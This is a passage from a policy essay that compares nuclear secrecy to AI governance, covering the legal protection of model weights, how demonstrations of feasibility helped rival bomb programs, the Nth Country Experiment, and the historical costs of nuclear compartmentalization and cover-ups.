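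Mark and Scher think the government could more easily require developers to get approval before they release a model. If courts treated this as a restriction on speech at all, they would probably consider it an administrative prior restraint, like a licensing system. Such a restraint is lawful if the agency has clear standards and decides promptly, developers can appeal to a court, and the government must justify any refusal. Even if a court applied its strictest ordinary test for laws that restrict particular content, the government might be able to rely on future risks. The Supreme Court allowed this in a 2010 case about training for terrorist groups, in which the government did not have to show that an attack on the United States was imminent.

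The weights of a model probably also have less constitutional protection than the algorithms used to train it. Mark and Scher base this on a case from the 1990s, in which a researcher named Bernstein challenged export rules that stopped him from publishing an encryption program. The courts sided with him because programmers read source code and use it to exchange ideas. Mark and Scher say the appeals court did not extend this protection to object code, the version of a program that only a machine can use. Engineers discuss training algorithms and teach them in graduate courses, but they don't read a model's trillions of weights to learn each other's ideas.

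The distinction is reasonable, but courts may not accept it. The Bernstein decision is not binding, and the Supreme Court has never settled whether software is speech. Mark and Scher also expect the First Amendment to protect text that people write with a model's help. A developer could argue that restricting the weights restricts everything people might write with them, much as restricting printing presses would restrict books.

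If Mark and Scher are right, the Constitution gives the most protection to the knowledge that is hardest to keep secret. A company can secure its model weights, which are a very large file, but an engineer who changes jobs can explain a training method to new colleagues in a conversation.

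## How much a rival learns from knowing that a thing can be done

A government that tests a bomb in public gives away much less than an engineer who takes a whole method to a new job, because outsiders learn only that some method works. How much this helps them depends on what was stopping them. If they doubted that anyone could do it, the news may be enough to make them start. If they didn't know how, it helps only as far as it points to a method, and if they have no uranium, it doesn't help at all.

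### How a demonstration unlocks money

Suppose a project costs 2 units and success is worth 20. A government breaks even if its chance of success is 10 percent. A government that estimates its chance at 5 percent expects to get back 1 unit for the 2 it spends, so it stays out.

The government's 5 percent came from multiplying two estimates, say a 10 percent chance that anybody could do it and a 50 percent chance that this country could if anybody could. When somebody else succeeds, the first estimate rises to 100 percent and the second stays the same. The government now has an even chance of success and expects to get back 10 units for the 2 it puts in.

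Another country might have thought the project 60 percent likely to be possible, but given itself only an 8 percent chance of succeeding if it was. Its overall chance of success would also have started at about 5 percent, and the same demonstration would raise it only to 8 percent, which is still too low to justify trying. A leak that the project is feasible therefore mostly brings in countries that had the means but doubted it could be done.

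A weapon also becomes more valuable to a country once its rival has it. If the bomb is worth 40 units to a country whose enemy already has one, its program breaks even at a 5 percent chance of success instead of 10, even if the country has learned nothing about its own chances. So when a government starts a program just after an enemy's test, the timing alone can't show whether the test convinced it that a bomb was feasible or made it want one more out of fear.

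### How a hint about the route saves time or money

Suppose there are five possible routes, exactly one works, and each takes two years to try. A team that tries them in turn will need two, four, six, eight or ten years, which averages six. If somebody names the right route, the team needs two years. Learning that two of the routes are dead ends helps less, reducing the average to four years.

A rich government can try all five routes at once, so it will finish in two years with or without the hint. The hint does save it a lot of money, because the government then pays for one route instead of five.

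A lower cost can also persuade a government to start a project it would otherwise have stayed out of. If the 2 units in the earlier example were the cost of trying five routes at once, a single route costs 0.4. A government that knows which route would work, if any does, then breaks even at a 2 percent chance of success. If it puts the chance at 5 percent, it should start, even though nobody has shown that the project is possible.

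Knowing that something is possible also helps people to keep going after a failure. Suppose that a team thinks there is a 50 percent chance that one of the five routes works, and that it tries three without success. It should now put the chance at about 29 percent, and whoever is paying may well stop. If the team knows that somebody else has succeeded by one of the five, it can be sure that the answer is one of the two that are left. The sociologist MacKenzie (1996), in *Knowing Machines*, compares this to learning to ride a bicycle. Watching an older sister ride doesn't teach a child how to do it, but it may keep the child from deciding after a few falls that it is impossible. (He wrote this chapter with Graham Spinardi.)

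### The argument that the main secret was out

Some of the project's own scientists thought before Hiroshima that the United States could not keep the bomb to itself for long. In June 1945 a committee at the Chicago laboratory, chaired by the physicist James Franck and including Szilard, sent its report to Washington. The Metallurgical Laboratory's *Report of the Committee on Political and Social Problems* (1945), now known as the Franck Report, argued that the bomb could remain a "secret weapon" for a few years at most, because scientists in other countries knew the facts it rested on. It predicted that an arms race would follow the first revelation that America had the bomb, unless there was effective international control.

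The committee thought there was some value in keeping the bomb's existence secret. One option it put forward was to hide the bomb for as long as possible, which would give the United States several more years of development before other countries started.

After Hiroshima, it was no longer possible to hide that a bomb could be built. A group calling itself the Atomic Scientists of Chicago said in a statement, quoted in Time's *Heads Up*, that this had been the greatest secret. The same statement said the Smyth Report had revealed "the most essential secret" by describing the road that development had to take. The group used a superlative for each secret, but its distinction between them was a good one. Other governments learned from Hiroshima that the project was worth paying for and from the Smyth Report what to spend the money on.

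The Federation of American Scientists' *Revisiting One World or None* (2007) recalls the early argument that there was no secret, and that any technically advanced nation could repeat the work "with adequate resources". The qualification matters because those resources had included several entire factories. The scientists were also arguing for international control, which was more urgent if the American monopoly would be short. In 1946 *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, a government plan for such control, said more cautiously that the situation would change profoundly within five to twenty years.

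There is good evidence that doubt had been holding governments back. MacKenzie writes that French, German and Soviet physicists do not seem to have widely shared their British and American colleagues' confidence during the war. The German and Soviet governments were not convinced until 1945 that a bomb was feasible enough to justify spending on the American scale.

Despite the spies' reports and Flerov's letters, Stalin made the bomb a top priority only after Hiroshima. A working bomb evidently persuaded him more than secret reports that other countries were trying to build one. But he also learned from Hiroshima that a likely adversary had the weapon, which might have been reason enough.

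France is a better test case, because it had no reason to fear a British bomb. After the war, many people in France thought a nuclear program was too ambitious for any country except a superpower. MacKenzie writes that the British test of October 1952 undermined this belief, and in 1954 the French government committed itself to building nuclear weapons. Everybody had known for seven years that a bomb was possible, but the French learned from Britain that a medium-sized European country could make one. China's test in 1964 also showed developing countries that they did not have to be highly industrialized to build a bomb. French politicians had other reasons for wanting a bomb, so the British test can explain only part of their decision.

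Information about feasibility can leak more than once, because each new country that succeeds shows similar countries something the first success did not.

### Forecasts of the Soviet bomb

If the main secret was out, the next question was how soon the Soviet Union would have a bomb. The historian Gordin's *How Long Until Armageddon?* collects American forecasts, and Steury's *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (2005) reviews those of the CIA, his employer. The Soviets tested their first bomb on 29 August 1949.

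| Forecaster | When | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Szilard | October 1945 | Perhaps six years, or 1951 |
| Groves | November 1945 | 15 to 20 years, if the Soviets worked in complete secrecy |
| Senator Arthur Vandenberg | December 1945 | Perhaps two years, or 1947 |
| Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz | 1946 | Five years, or 1951 |
| CIA | October 1946 | Between 1950 and 1953 |
| Arthur Compton | 1948 | At least four years, or 1952, and possibly not before 1970 |
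| CIA | 24 August 1949 | Most probably mid-1953 |

Almost everyone expected the first Soviet atomic bomb later than it came. Gordin found that people with more access to secret information tended to guess later dates than people with less, and so were further off. Groves, who knew the most, gave three different ranges in three months. He knew how much of the work on the American bomb had been industrial, and he didn't think the Soviet economy could do the same.

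Gordin does not think the physicists who said there was no secret reasoned any better than Groves, although this looks like a victory for them. The problems Groves expected, such as the shortage of uranium and the ruined factories, were what slowed the Soviets most. His mistake was to assume a normal economy, when Stalin could force a poor country to build an atomic industry by sacrificing almost everything else.

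The forecasters also meant different things by having a bomb. Some may have meant a first test, others a stockpile. "Five years" was a popular estimate throughout the period, and people were still giving it in 1949. Because the predicted date kept moving later, the estimate is weak evidence of how hard the task was.

The CIA's estimates of when the Soviet Union would have an atomic bomb became more exact but less accurate over time. By the summer of 1948, the agency's *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* gave mid-1950 as the earliest "remotely possible" date. Steury blames the inaccuracy partly on the use of the American project as a timetable, which did not account for published information, spies, German scientists or the "incalculable advantage" of knowing that the bomb would work.

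One of the agency's calculations gives a rough idea of how large that advantage was. In June 1947 analysts judged that the Soviets had at best a small trial reactor, the stage Fermi had reached in December 1942. The Americans had taken about two years and seven months to get from there to their first test. The analysts added the same interval and got January 1950 as the "absolute lower limit" for a Soviet bomb.

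The Soviets beat that limit by about five months. If the analysts were right about the starting point, everything the Soviets had learned from Hiroshima, the Smyth Report and the spies made them only five months faster over this stretch than the Americans had been. The Soviets were quite likely further along in 1947, in which case they gained even less. A chemical plant in Germany was sending them enough of a purified metal used in uranium production to make as much as 60 tons of uranium a month. The analysts knew this but relied instead on their geological surveys, which indicated that there could not be enough ore.

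The knowledge may have been worth more than a few months. The Soviet Union had just lost much of its industry in the war and without help would presumably have been slower than the United States, so the fact that it kept up with the American pace needs explaining.

Espionage is part of the explanation, so the Soviet case is a poor measure of what a country can do when it knows only that a bomb is possible. According to *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, the leaders of the Soviet project had reason to fear execution if the first test failed, so a design that had already worked was very valuable to them. The essay also argues that stolen information weakened the Western effort to buy up the world's uranium. Soviet ore was poor, but it was good enough for making plutonium, and spies had told Moscow how to use plutonium in a bomb. The essay agrees with Gordin, however, that the Soviet Union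 could have built a bomb before long without spies.

Yuli Khariton, who led the design work, later said that the stolen information had not substantially reduced the number of experiments. He had a motive for saying so, because Russians were disputing whether scientists or spies deserved the credit. But his claim fits with other details MacKenzie reports about the project. When Khariton asked for 70 people, officials wanted to know why he needed so many, and he ended up needing many times that number.

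What the Soviets did save was duplicated effort. They knew that both plutonium and uranium-235 had worked, so they could concentrate on plutonium at first and separate uranium at a slower pace. This is what one would expect from the example of the rich government, which already tries several routes at once and for which a hint saves more money than time. (Holloway's statement that the Soviets pursued every path is compatible with this, since they did not have to pursue every path equally fast.)

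### The Nth Country Experiment

In the 1960s the Livermore weapons laboratory ran an experiment to find out whether a country could design a credible nuclear weapon, one with a militarily significant explosive power, without any secret information. American analysts had worried about which country would be the fourth to get the bomb, and after France became the fourth in 1960, they began to speak of the "Nth country". The National Security Archive (2025), a research group that gets government documents declassified, has published what the government has released about the experiment.

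The experiment began in the spring of 1964 with two physicists who had recently finished their doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn. Robert Selden joined them in March 1965, and Pipkorn left the next year. They could use anything in the open literature and get unclassified help with computing and technical questions. They worked inside a weapons laboratory but had to carefully avoid classified information.

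The organizers guarded against even very small hints about what was feasible. The physicists could communicate with their supervising committee only in writing, because they might have learned from an expert's raised eyebrows that they were on the right track. They also needed security clearances to read their own work, since the law treated any weapon design they produced as Restricted Data.

The laboratory expected the experiment to take a year. It took three years and about three person-years of work. It ended in April 1967 with a "hypothetical test", in which Livermore's experts evaluated the design on paper.

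A State Department notice said that three young physicists, working part-time, had produced a workable bomb design. Newspapers repeated the story after 2003, and many people now cite it as proof that designing a bomb is easy.

Wellerstein (2012), in *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)*, is skeptical. The government has deleted nearly everything in the report that would show whether the design was any good. The surviving part of the laboratory's review says that its detailed calculations did not match two of the figures the physicists gave, and that their confidence in the expected explosion seemed unwarranted. Dobson recalled decades later that James Frank, a senior weapons designer, had told him the bomb would have been "on the same order of magnitude as Hiroshima". Wellerstein points out that this could mean almost anything. His hunch is that the bomb would have produced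 a few kilotons at most.

The documents released since then slightly support the other side. Frank, an experienced designer at the laboratory, called the experiment a success when he introduced the physicists' briefings to officials. But in the released text he did not say what counted as success, and a design can be credible without performing as its designers predict.

Even if the design was good, it was only a design, because the organizers had deliberately left out engineering and manufacturing. Nobody had to produce or shape plutonium, assemble a device safely, or test whether the calculations were right. The three person-years of physics cost very little compared with making the plutonium. The report estimated that the plants would cost an Nth country about $60 million, and that running them would take several hundred people and about $10 million a year.

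The physicists were not typical, either. Someone asked at a briefing whether any three physicists could have done the same, and Frank didn't think so. These three were in the top quarter of Americans with physics doctorates. They also chose a harder approach than necessary because they found it more interesting, which a government in a hurry might not have allowed.

The experiment provides little evidence of how much the physicists gained from knowing that a bomb was possible, because Livermore had no comparison group without that knowledge. The physicists did list it as one of their advantages over the wartime scientists, along with twenty years of published research. The experiment does suggest that a small, talented group could get far in designing a bomb on paper once both feasibility and the general route were public.

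### Tacit knowledge, materials and industry

Early estimates of the staff needed for the wartime project had also been low. In May 1942 Oppenheimer thought that "three experienced men and perhaps an equal number of younger ones" could solve the theoretical problems of designing a bomb. The first plan for his laboratory provided for 38 scientists and assistants and five secretaries. Less than three years later the laboratory had a technical staff of about 3,000.

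MacKenzie and Spinardi use this growth as evidence that building a bomb depends heavily on tacit knowledge. Physicists had expected the rest to be straightforward once they had enough uranium or plutonium. Most of the problems that surprised them were practical, such as working with unfamiliar materials, and practical problems can take hundreds of people to solve even when the principle is simple.

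Britain's experience is especially good evidence because the British started with much more than the knowledge that a bomb could be built. More than twenty of their scientists had worked at Los Alamos, and some of them later wrote a manual from memory, hoping to copy the American bomb without repeating the work. The first plan for Britain's atomic research establishment, in 1944, called for fewer than 400 staff. By the start of 1952, the program employed more than 5,000 non-industrial staff, over 1,000 of them on weapons.

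The dates in the table come from MacKenzie and Spinardi, and some are approximate.

| Country | Program began | First atomic test | Years taken | Further years to first hydrogen bomb test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | 3 | 7 |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | 4 | 4 |
| Britain | 1947 | 1952 | 5 | 5 |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | 5 | 8 |
| China | about 1955 | 1964 | about 9 | 3 |
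| India | about 1964 | 1974 | about 10 | none |

No later country built an atomic bomb faster than the first one did, although all of them knew that it was possible and roughly how to do it. If lack of information had been the main obstacle, one would expect them to have been quicker. But the table counts from the start of each program, so it can't show whether a feasibility leak affects a country's decision to start one. Most of the later programs also had less money than the Manhattan Project, and the British one had to compete with other government departments for skilled staff.

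By contrast, the Soviet Union, Britain and China all went from an atomic bomb to a hydrogen bomb faster than the United States did. This is true even if one counts the more powerful Soviet test of 1955 instead of the one in 1953, which makes the Soviet interval six years. Doubts about whether the early designs could work had helped to delay the Americans, and the other countries did not have to share those doubts. They also already had reactors, plants and experienced designers. Knowing that a thing can be done seems to save the most time when a country already has everything else it needs.

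The American laboratory at Livermore opened in 1952 with access to all the documents at Los Alamos, but its first two tests failed. One left the device's tower still standing. Dennis takes this to show that good people with every document can still fail for lack of experience. But Livermore had deliberately tried something new instead of copying Los Alamos. Foreign programs, which had far less help, all seem to have succeeded with their first tests, and MacKenzie and Spinardi admit that this counts against a strong version of their view.

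They admit other weaknesses too. Nearly every program had to make its own bomb material as well as design the bomb, so nobody can say how long the design alone would have taken. Some of their evidence comes from interviews with weapons designers, who stressed the importance of experience at a time when a nuclear test ban threatened to end it. And countries can get some of the relevant skills from civilian nuclear power.

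Pakistan's program avoids some of these problems. American officials say that China gave Pakistan a complete design that had worked in a test, yet Pakistan reportedly still took several years to master it. Iraq spent about fifteen years and a great deal of money on a program that had not produced a bomb by 1991. It had searched the open literature thoroughly and bought much of the equipment it needed, but it was short of skilled people, and Israel had bombed its reactor in 1981. Dennis calls the lack of tacit knowledge a "show slower" rather than a show stopper, which seems about right.

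### What held most countries back

The fact that only five countries had the hydrogen bomb by 1979 is weaker evidence that secrecy worked than Warren thought. Those five were also the first to test an atomic bomb, and all of them had the hydrogen bomb by 1968. The only other country that had openly tested a nuclear device was India, which did so in 1974. So secrecy about the hydrogen bomb had stopped at most one of the countries known to have tested an atomic bomb, and India had only had five years to try. Getting an atomic bomb was a much larger obstacle, even though its feasibility and general principles had been public since 1945.

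People who reasoned mainly from what was known expected many more nuclear powers than emerged. In 1963 President Kennedy warned that there might be 15 or 20 by the 1970s. In 1946 Bethe and Seitz had given an estimate of five years for the Soviet Union, France, China, Argentina, Sweden and Switzerland to build a bomb. The estimate was fairly good for the Soviet Union, but France took until 1960 and China until 1964, and the other three never built one.

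Before August 1945, doubt that an atomic bomb could be built was probably the main reason capable governments had not seriously tried. Hiroshima removed most of that doubt at once, and no later disclosure can have mattered as much. Without Hiroshima, the Soviet Union would probably have started a large program some years later than it did, since even good intelligence had not persuaded Stalin to fund one. The middle powers still had some doubt about whether they could build a bomb themselves, which the British and Chinese tests reduced.

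Knowing which methods worked mattered less. It saved the Soviet Union the expense of pursuing every method equally hard, and probably some time. A poorer country that could afford to try only one method at a time would have gained more, but such a country usually also lacked the factories.

From the 1950s on, the main limits on building a bomb were materials, industry, skilled people and whether a government wanted one enough to pay for them. Sweden and Switzerland had good physicists, advanced industry and access to the Smyth Report, so secrecy about how the bomb worked can't explain why they never built one.

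## What nuclear secrecy cost

If a shortage of materials and industry did most to keep the bomb from other countries, the benefits of secrecy do less to justify the harm it caused. Wellerstein, in *The legacy of nuclear secrecy in the United States*, describes American physicists grappling with a "problem of secrecy", which was how to protect the country and still let research flourish. Some of the harm followed from the rules even when officials applied them honestly, and some arose because a rule for hiding information from an enemy can also hide it from Congress, voters and lawyers.

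### Scientists who could not compare notes

In February 1944 Szilard, by then at the Chicago laboratory, wrote notes for a talk with Vannevar Bush, *Proposed Conversation with Bush* (Szilard, 1944). He complained that since the fall of 1940 the project's managers had forbidden groups working on related uranium problems to exchange views freely. At Columbia, he and Fermi studied fission while Harold Urey's group worked on separating isotopes, but nobody connected the two subjects. The physicists had made the relevant measurements but did not realize that a bomb made from separated uranium-235 could be small. The US government learned this in mid-1941 from the British, whose physicists were free to discuss both subjects.

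This was Szilard's most specific charge against compartmentalization, but it is only partly convincing. Frisch and Peierls did their calculation in Britain in the spring of 1940, before the American restrictions began, and the Americans missed it then too. The restrictions may explain why the Americans still hadn't seen it a year later.

Szilard also thought that the project would have had a faster and cheaper way to separate uranium if more scientists had known the basic facts. He argued that the government should inform many people because nobody can tell beforehand who will have the right idea. A much better method was possible. The Manhattan Project had tried centrifuges without success, but Bernstein describes how Gernot Zippe, an Austrian prisoner in the Soviet Union, designed a far more efficient one after the war. Zippe had never seen a centrifuge before, which supports Szilard's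 point that nobody could have picked him in advance. But he started with only an antiquated machine and some outdated literature, so he is a poor example of what free exchange can do.

Szilard blamed other delays on managers who kept scientists out of decisions, which is a different fault from keeping scientists apart. He wrote that the project lost four months on an engineering firm that couldn't do the job, and five when a committee moved an experimental reactor from Chicago to Tennessee. Both faults contributed to what the Chicago staff called the "question-answer game". Engineers at du Pont, the company building the Hanford reactors, might ask what distance between reactors would be safe. The scientists would make the most pessimistic assumptions they could and answer ten miles. Szilard wrote that if they had been working on the plan as a whole, they would have weighed safety against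 the waste of men, materials and time, and given a very different answer.

These notes are one angry man's case against his superiors, and his forecasts were too gloomy. He gave the Hanford reactors and the Oak Ridge gaseous diffusion plant little better than even odds of working, and both worked.

Groves conceded Szilard's main point to a Senate committee in February 1946. Quist quotes him as saying that a scientist does a better job the more he knows about his own and related fields, but that "military security overrides that". In his memoirs, Groves claimed that compartmentalization had made the project more efficient, because people stuck to their own work. Goldberg (1995), in *Groves and the Scientists*, says that Groves saw the scientists' contribution as one of many critical components. Somebody building several factories at once does need most people to get on with their jobs, but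 that is a much weaker reason for separating physicists from the colleagues who needed their results.

Los Alamos was more open on the inside, but access depended on badge color. Bernstein, drawing on Wellerstein's history *Restricted Data*, writes that Oppenheimer ran a weekly colloquium for everyone with a white badge, while technicians with red badges could learn a lot about their own jobs but nothing beyond them.

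In *Los Alamos From Below*, the physicist Richard Feynman recalled that the Army had picked clever young men with engineering ability, sent them to Los Alamos and put them to work on IBM calculating machines without telling them what the numbers meant. They finished three problems in nine months. After Oppenheimer got permission for Feynman to explain the project to them, they finished nine problems in three months, nine times the earlier rate.

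Feynman gave all the credit to the explanation. Better management probably deserves some of it, since he had just replaced a supervisor who had become absorbed in playing with the machines. But the men also began inventing improvements. When they found a mistake, they saw that it had spread only to nearby numbers, so they recalculated a small stack of cards around it while the main stack kept running. They would have been unlikely to think of this without the explanation.

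Quist offers a good reason why the Manhattan Project succeeded anyway. The project employed most of the leading nuclear scientists in the Allied countries, so the people best able to use the information already worked there. Later projects did not have this advantage. When Bernstein arrived at Los Alamos for a summer job in 1957, nobody would tell him or his office mate anything, including what they were supposed to be doing, so they worked on a physics problem of their own.

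Research on controlled fusion, a possible source of power, was also secret that summer. A little over a year later, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union presented their work at a conference in Geneva. Bernstein judged that the Americans had more to learn from the Russians than to teach them.

Industry had similar trouble. Time reported that many companies refused to join the Atomic Energy Commission's program after the war, and that a committee of businessmen told the commission they couldn't help until they knew more. (A member of the commission's staff retorted that industry was "drooling" to get hold of atomic processes.)

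### Uranium in the next room

The Army's rules also put workers in danger. Explore Oak Ridge's *How a 26-Year-Old Physicist May Have Saved Oak Ridge From Nuclear Disaster* gives 1944 as the date when staff at the Y-12 plant were starting to separate uranium-235 and practicing the chemistry for purifying it. They kept measuring the uranium incorrectly, even with written instructions from Los Alamos. The Army wanted to keep Los Alamos's information at Los Alamos, but the physicist Emilio Segrè insisted on going to see what the staff were doing.

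According to Feynman, Segrè saw workers wheeling a large container of uranium solution and asked whether they would handle the purified material the same way. They said they would. When he asked whether it might explode, it was the first they had heard of the danger. The Army took their alarm as proof that it should never have let any information reach them.

Army officers had considered the danger, but they knew only roughly how much uranium a bomb needed and had concluded that the plant would never hold that much. They did not know that water slows neutrons, which lets a chain reaction start with far less uranium in a solution. The burst of radiation from such an accident can kill people nearby, though it would not destroy a city. The effect of slow neutrons on uranium-235 had been in the physics journals since 1939, so any German nuclear physicist knew about it, but the people at risk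 did not.

Oppenheimer had two groups calculate how much uranium the Oak Ridge plant could safely keep together, and sent Feynman there with the results. The colonel in charge wanted him to give the staff safety rules without explaining how neutrons behave. As Oppenheimer had coached him to, Feynman answered that Los Alamos could not accept responsibility for the plant unless the staff fully understood the problem. The colonel thought for five minutes and agreed.

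Feynman believed that people could not follow such rules without understanding them. At the plant, for example, Segrè had noticed large lots of boxes in one room but missed the boxes on the other side of the wall. Neutrons pass through walls, so a foreman who knew only how many boxes a room could hold might have obeyed the rule and still caused an accident.

After Feynman's lecture, the Oak Ridge engineers formed groups to do their own calculations and began to redesign the plant. They wanted to make sure that uranium could not pile up if any one valve stuck. (Feynman found a valve they had overlooked by pointing at a symbol on the blueprints that he thought might be a window.)

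He told this story decades later and enjoyed telling it. His claim that the plant would have blown up is surely too strong, but the danger was real. In 1958 uranium solution collected in a drum at Y-12 and started a chain reaction that exposed eight workers to radiation. The staff knew about the hazard by then, so telling workers the truth had not made the plant perfectly safe, but it had let them look for problems that no visitor would have found.

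Some workers may have been at risk because they knew a material only by its code name. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Radiation and Safety Monitoring*, the physicist James Schoke recalls that people at the Chicago laboratory were stealing uranium, which was called "T metal". He built instruments to detect it, at first mainly to catch the thieves.

### What Moscow knew before Congress

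While the Army was withholding information from Oak Ridge's chemists, Klaus Fuchs was learning how to make a plutonium bomb. Fuchs, a German-born physicist, came to Los Alamos with the British scientists and lived in the same dormitory as Feynman. When Feynman's wife died, Feynman borrowed Fuchs's car to go to Albuquerque. He learned only later that Fuchs had been using it to take secrets to Santa Fe.

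Compartmentalization limits a spy to what his job requires, but Fuchs's job required him to know a great deal. Oppenheimer had relaxed the rules at Los Alamos, which may be why it lost so many secrets, but Soviet intelligence also got plant designs from Oak Ridge, where the rules were much tighter. Strict compartments probably made spies less useful without doing much to stop those in the best positions.

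Most of the US government knew less about the bomb than the Soviet leadership did. Soviet intelligence began reporting on it to Moscow in 1941. In 1943 Truman, then a senator investigating wasteful war spending, asked about Hanford, but dropped the matter when Stimson asked him to. He got his first full briefing on the bomb on 25 April 1945, nearly two weeks after becoming president. A few leaders in each house of Congress knew what the project was for, but the other members funded it without knowing.

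Groves did not know how much Fuchs and the other spies had given away, so keeping the project secret from Congress looks absurd only in hindsight. Telling several hundred politicians in 1943 would have been a real risk. Although the secrecy failed against the Soviet Union, it largely worked against Germany, the wartime enemy, whose intelligence services never learned much.

The treatment of Szilard's petition is harder to defend. In July 1945 he asked scientists to sign an appeal to Truman not to use the bomb on Japan unless the United States had published its peace terms in detail and Japan had refused to surrender. *Leo Szilard's Fight to Stop the Bomb* (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, 2016) points out that compartmentalization reduced the number of possible signers, because many workers did not know they were making a bomb. Military authorities stopped the petition at Oak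 Ridge, saying that it implied a usable bomb existed.

That was a real security concern, but it did not apply to sending the petition to the president, who already knew. Groves made Szilard send it through official channels and did not pass it to Stimson's office until August, when an assistant filed it as "Secret". Neither Stimson nor Truman saw it. Groves had also looked for a way to punish Szilard. *Groves Seeks Evidence, July 4, 1945* reproduces his letter asking Churchill's science adviser about a 1943 meeting with Szilard. If Szilard had mentioned secret information at that meeting, Groves could have had him charged under the Espionage Act.

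Truman should have been the one to reject Szilard's petition, though it would probably not have changed the decision. Oppenheimer, Fermi, Lawrence and Compton had already advised that they saw no acceptable alternative to using the bomb.

### The decision to build the hydrogen bomb

A small group also decided whether to build a hydrogen bomb. After the first Soviet atomic test, in August 1949, some officials and scientists pressed for this far more powerful weapon. *Atomic Shield*, Hewlett and Duncan's official history of the Atomic Energy Commission, dates the crucial meeting of the commission's General Advisory Committee to 28–30 October. The committee, chaired by Oppenheimer, advised against an all-out effort to build the bomb. Three of the five commissioners, including Smyth, agreed. Truman then consulted three senior officials, and on 31 January 1950 he announced that the work would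 go ahead.

The public knew that a hydrogen bomb was under discussion, because a senator had mentioned it on television in November, but it did not know what the advisers had recommended or why. British police arrested Fuchs two days after Truman's announcement. Soviet officials knew more about the technical side than the American public did, because Fuchs had passed them information.

Protecting technical secrets did not require officials to hide the arguments about whether the country should want the weapon. The advisers thought the government could release enough for a public statement of policy without revealing how the bomb might work. The closed debate could be defended as a way to keep the Soviet government from learning that American experts took the weapon seriously, but Truman's announcement revealed that anyway.

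An open debate would have let more people check the reasoning. The two sides were arguing over a design that soon proved unworkable, and more physicists might have noticed the problem earlier. The debate might well have ended the same way, though, given how much the Soviet test had frightened people.

### Experiments kept secret to avoid lawsuits

Between 1945 and 1947, doctors working for the bomb project and then the Atomic Energy Commission injected eighteen patients with plutonium to learn how the body distributes and excretes it. Nobody expected the injections to help them. In 1995 the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments (ACHRE), which the US government set up to investigate such cases, reported on how officials had kept the injections secret.

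In December 1946 a medical officer recommended declassifying a report on two of the patients because it contained nothing that the rules protected. The commission took over from the Army on 1 January 1947, and by the end of February one of its declassification officers had decided against release. He thought the report's "coldly scientific" tone would have a very poor effect on the public, and that without written proof of consent the government could face "a devastating lawsuit". A fuller report from 1950, whose data became the basis for many plutonium safety procedures, was not available to the public until 1971.

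In April 1947 the commission's general manager, Carroll Wilson, ruled that experiments had to offer patients some hope of benefit, and that doctors had to certify in writing that the patients understood and were willing. This was an improvement for future patients, but the commission also used the new standard to decide which earlier experiments it could declassify. It kept the plutonium injections secret because they had violated that standard.

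According to ACHRE, staff from the Atomic Energy Commission's insurance and public relations branches reviewed medical papers before release until at least April 1949. In September 1947 the commission's acting medical adviser proposed that papers be unclassified only if, among other conditions, they would not cause "mass hysteria" or encourage claims against the commission. He also wanted to classify medical reports on accidental chain reactions, the kind of accident Feynman had gone to Oak Ridge to prevent.

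Meanwhile, the commission said publicly that secrecy in science should cover only national security. But ACHRE found that the commission denied sponsoring any human experiments, and that researchers studying fallout used a cover story to collect the bones of stillborn infants.

Officials could have argued in their defense that the country needed the nuclear program and that a scandal might cripple it. ACHRE acknowledges that some may have sincerely equated bad publicity with a danger to national security. But this reasoning would let a government classify anything that would make an important program unpopular, including facts that should make it unpopular. The government has rarely classified the existence of such research since about 1950, so it evidently could manage without this kind of secrecy.

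The committee also acknowledged that some of the secrecy was justified. Even so, AIP's *Panel Releases Report on Human Radiation Experiments* (1995) quotes its judgment that the physical harm from the radiation was probably less than the damage done by "the initial secrecy, however well motivated" and the later dishonesty. That judgment is about trust, which is hard to measure, and the archives don't help measure it. DOE's *Human Radiation Experiments*, the Energy Department's online edition of the findings, notes that the department could find only fragments of the records of its old insurance and declassification branches.

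The damage at Oak Ridge was a side effect of secrecy meant to protect the bomb, since the officers there would have gained nothing from an accident. The commission's handling of the plutonium patients was an attempt to escape scrutiny. Both motives played some part in Groves's handling of the petition. The law professor Sudha Setty makes a similar distinction in her review of *Restricted Data*. *Roundtable Review 15-11* (Rindzevičiūtė, Falcone and colleagues, 2023) summarizes her view that officials used nuclear secrecy for security and also to cover up inefficiency and harm to people and the environment. Better rules about who needs to know what can reduce the harm done by secrecy meant for security, but reducing the harm done by cover-ups requires somebody outside the organization who can see what it is hiding.

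### What the time was worth

The main argument for secrecy, despite these drawbacks, is that it gained time. It preserved surprise against Germany, although the best-known claim, that withholding the graphite result misled German physicists, is doubtful, and the British missed graphite too. It is also hard to believe that secrecy didn't delay the Soviet Union at all, since most Soviet engineers never saw the spies' documents and complete openness would have saved them more effort.

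Quist points out that secrecy's delay to a rival has to be weighed against its delay to one's own side. If, to use invented figures, secrecy delays a rival by a year and you by four months, you gain eight months on the rival. In peacetime that gain may be all that matters, but in a war the four-month delay is itself a loss, and Stimson had told Groves to save every day he could. According to a postwar report on American wartime science that Quist quotes, enemy scientists had often discovered for themselves what Americans were guarding, and secrecy "merely slowed down our own production".

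Secrecy also costs money. Quist puts the cost of all American government classification, nuclear and otherwise, at about $5.2 billion in fiscal year 2000, including contractors' spending.

In November 1945 the Tolman Committee, which Groves had asked for a declassification policy, thought there were probably good reasons to control a lot of scientific information if war was likely within five or ten years, but that doing so would weaken the country "disastrously" after perhaps twenty. After a conference in 1955, Frederick Seitz and Eugene Wigner warned that it would be very hard to stay ahead if the Soviets learned everything the Americans knew and the Americans learned nothing in return. This is a good argument against one-sided openness and for exchanges like the later one on fusion.

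In *The Weapon of Openness* (1989), the Dartmouth physicist Arthur Kantrowitz turned the point about timing into a general theory. He defined openness as public access to the information needed for public decisions, and accepted that it also strengthens adversaries. But he argued that people inside a secret project tend to settle technical disputes by politics because they cannot call on outside experts, and that waste and self-dealing grow without outside scrutiny. In his view, an open society that turns to secrecy in an emergency keeps its good habits for a while but loses them if the secrecy lasts. He could therefore explain why the Manhattan Project succeeded despite its secrecy.

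Critics reply that he gives few examples and that nobody has demonstrated the decay. The National Security Agency and the big defense contractors have worked in secret for decades, and they were not obviously much worse at their work in the 1980s than in the 1950s. Private companies also develop many successful products in secret. If the harm from secrecy stays roughly constant, a government can reasonably accept it as long as the benefits are larger.

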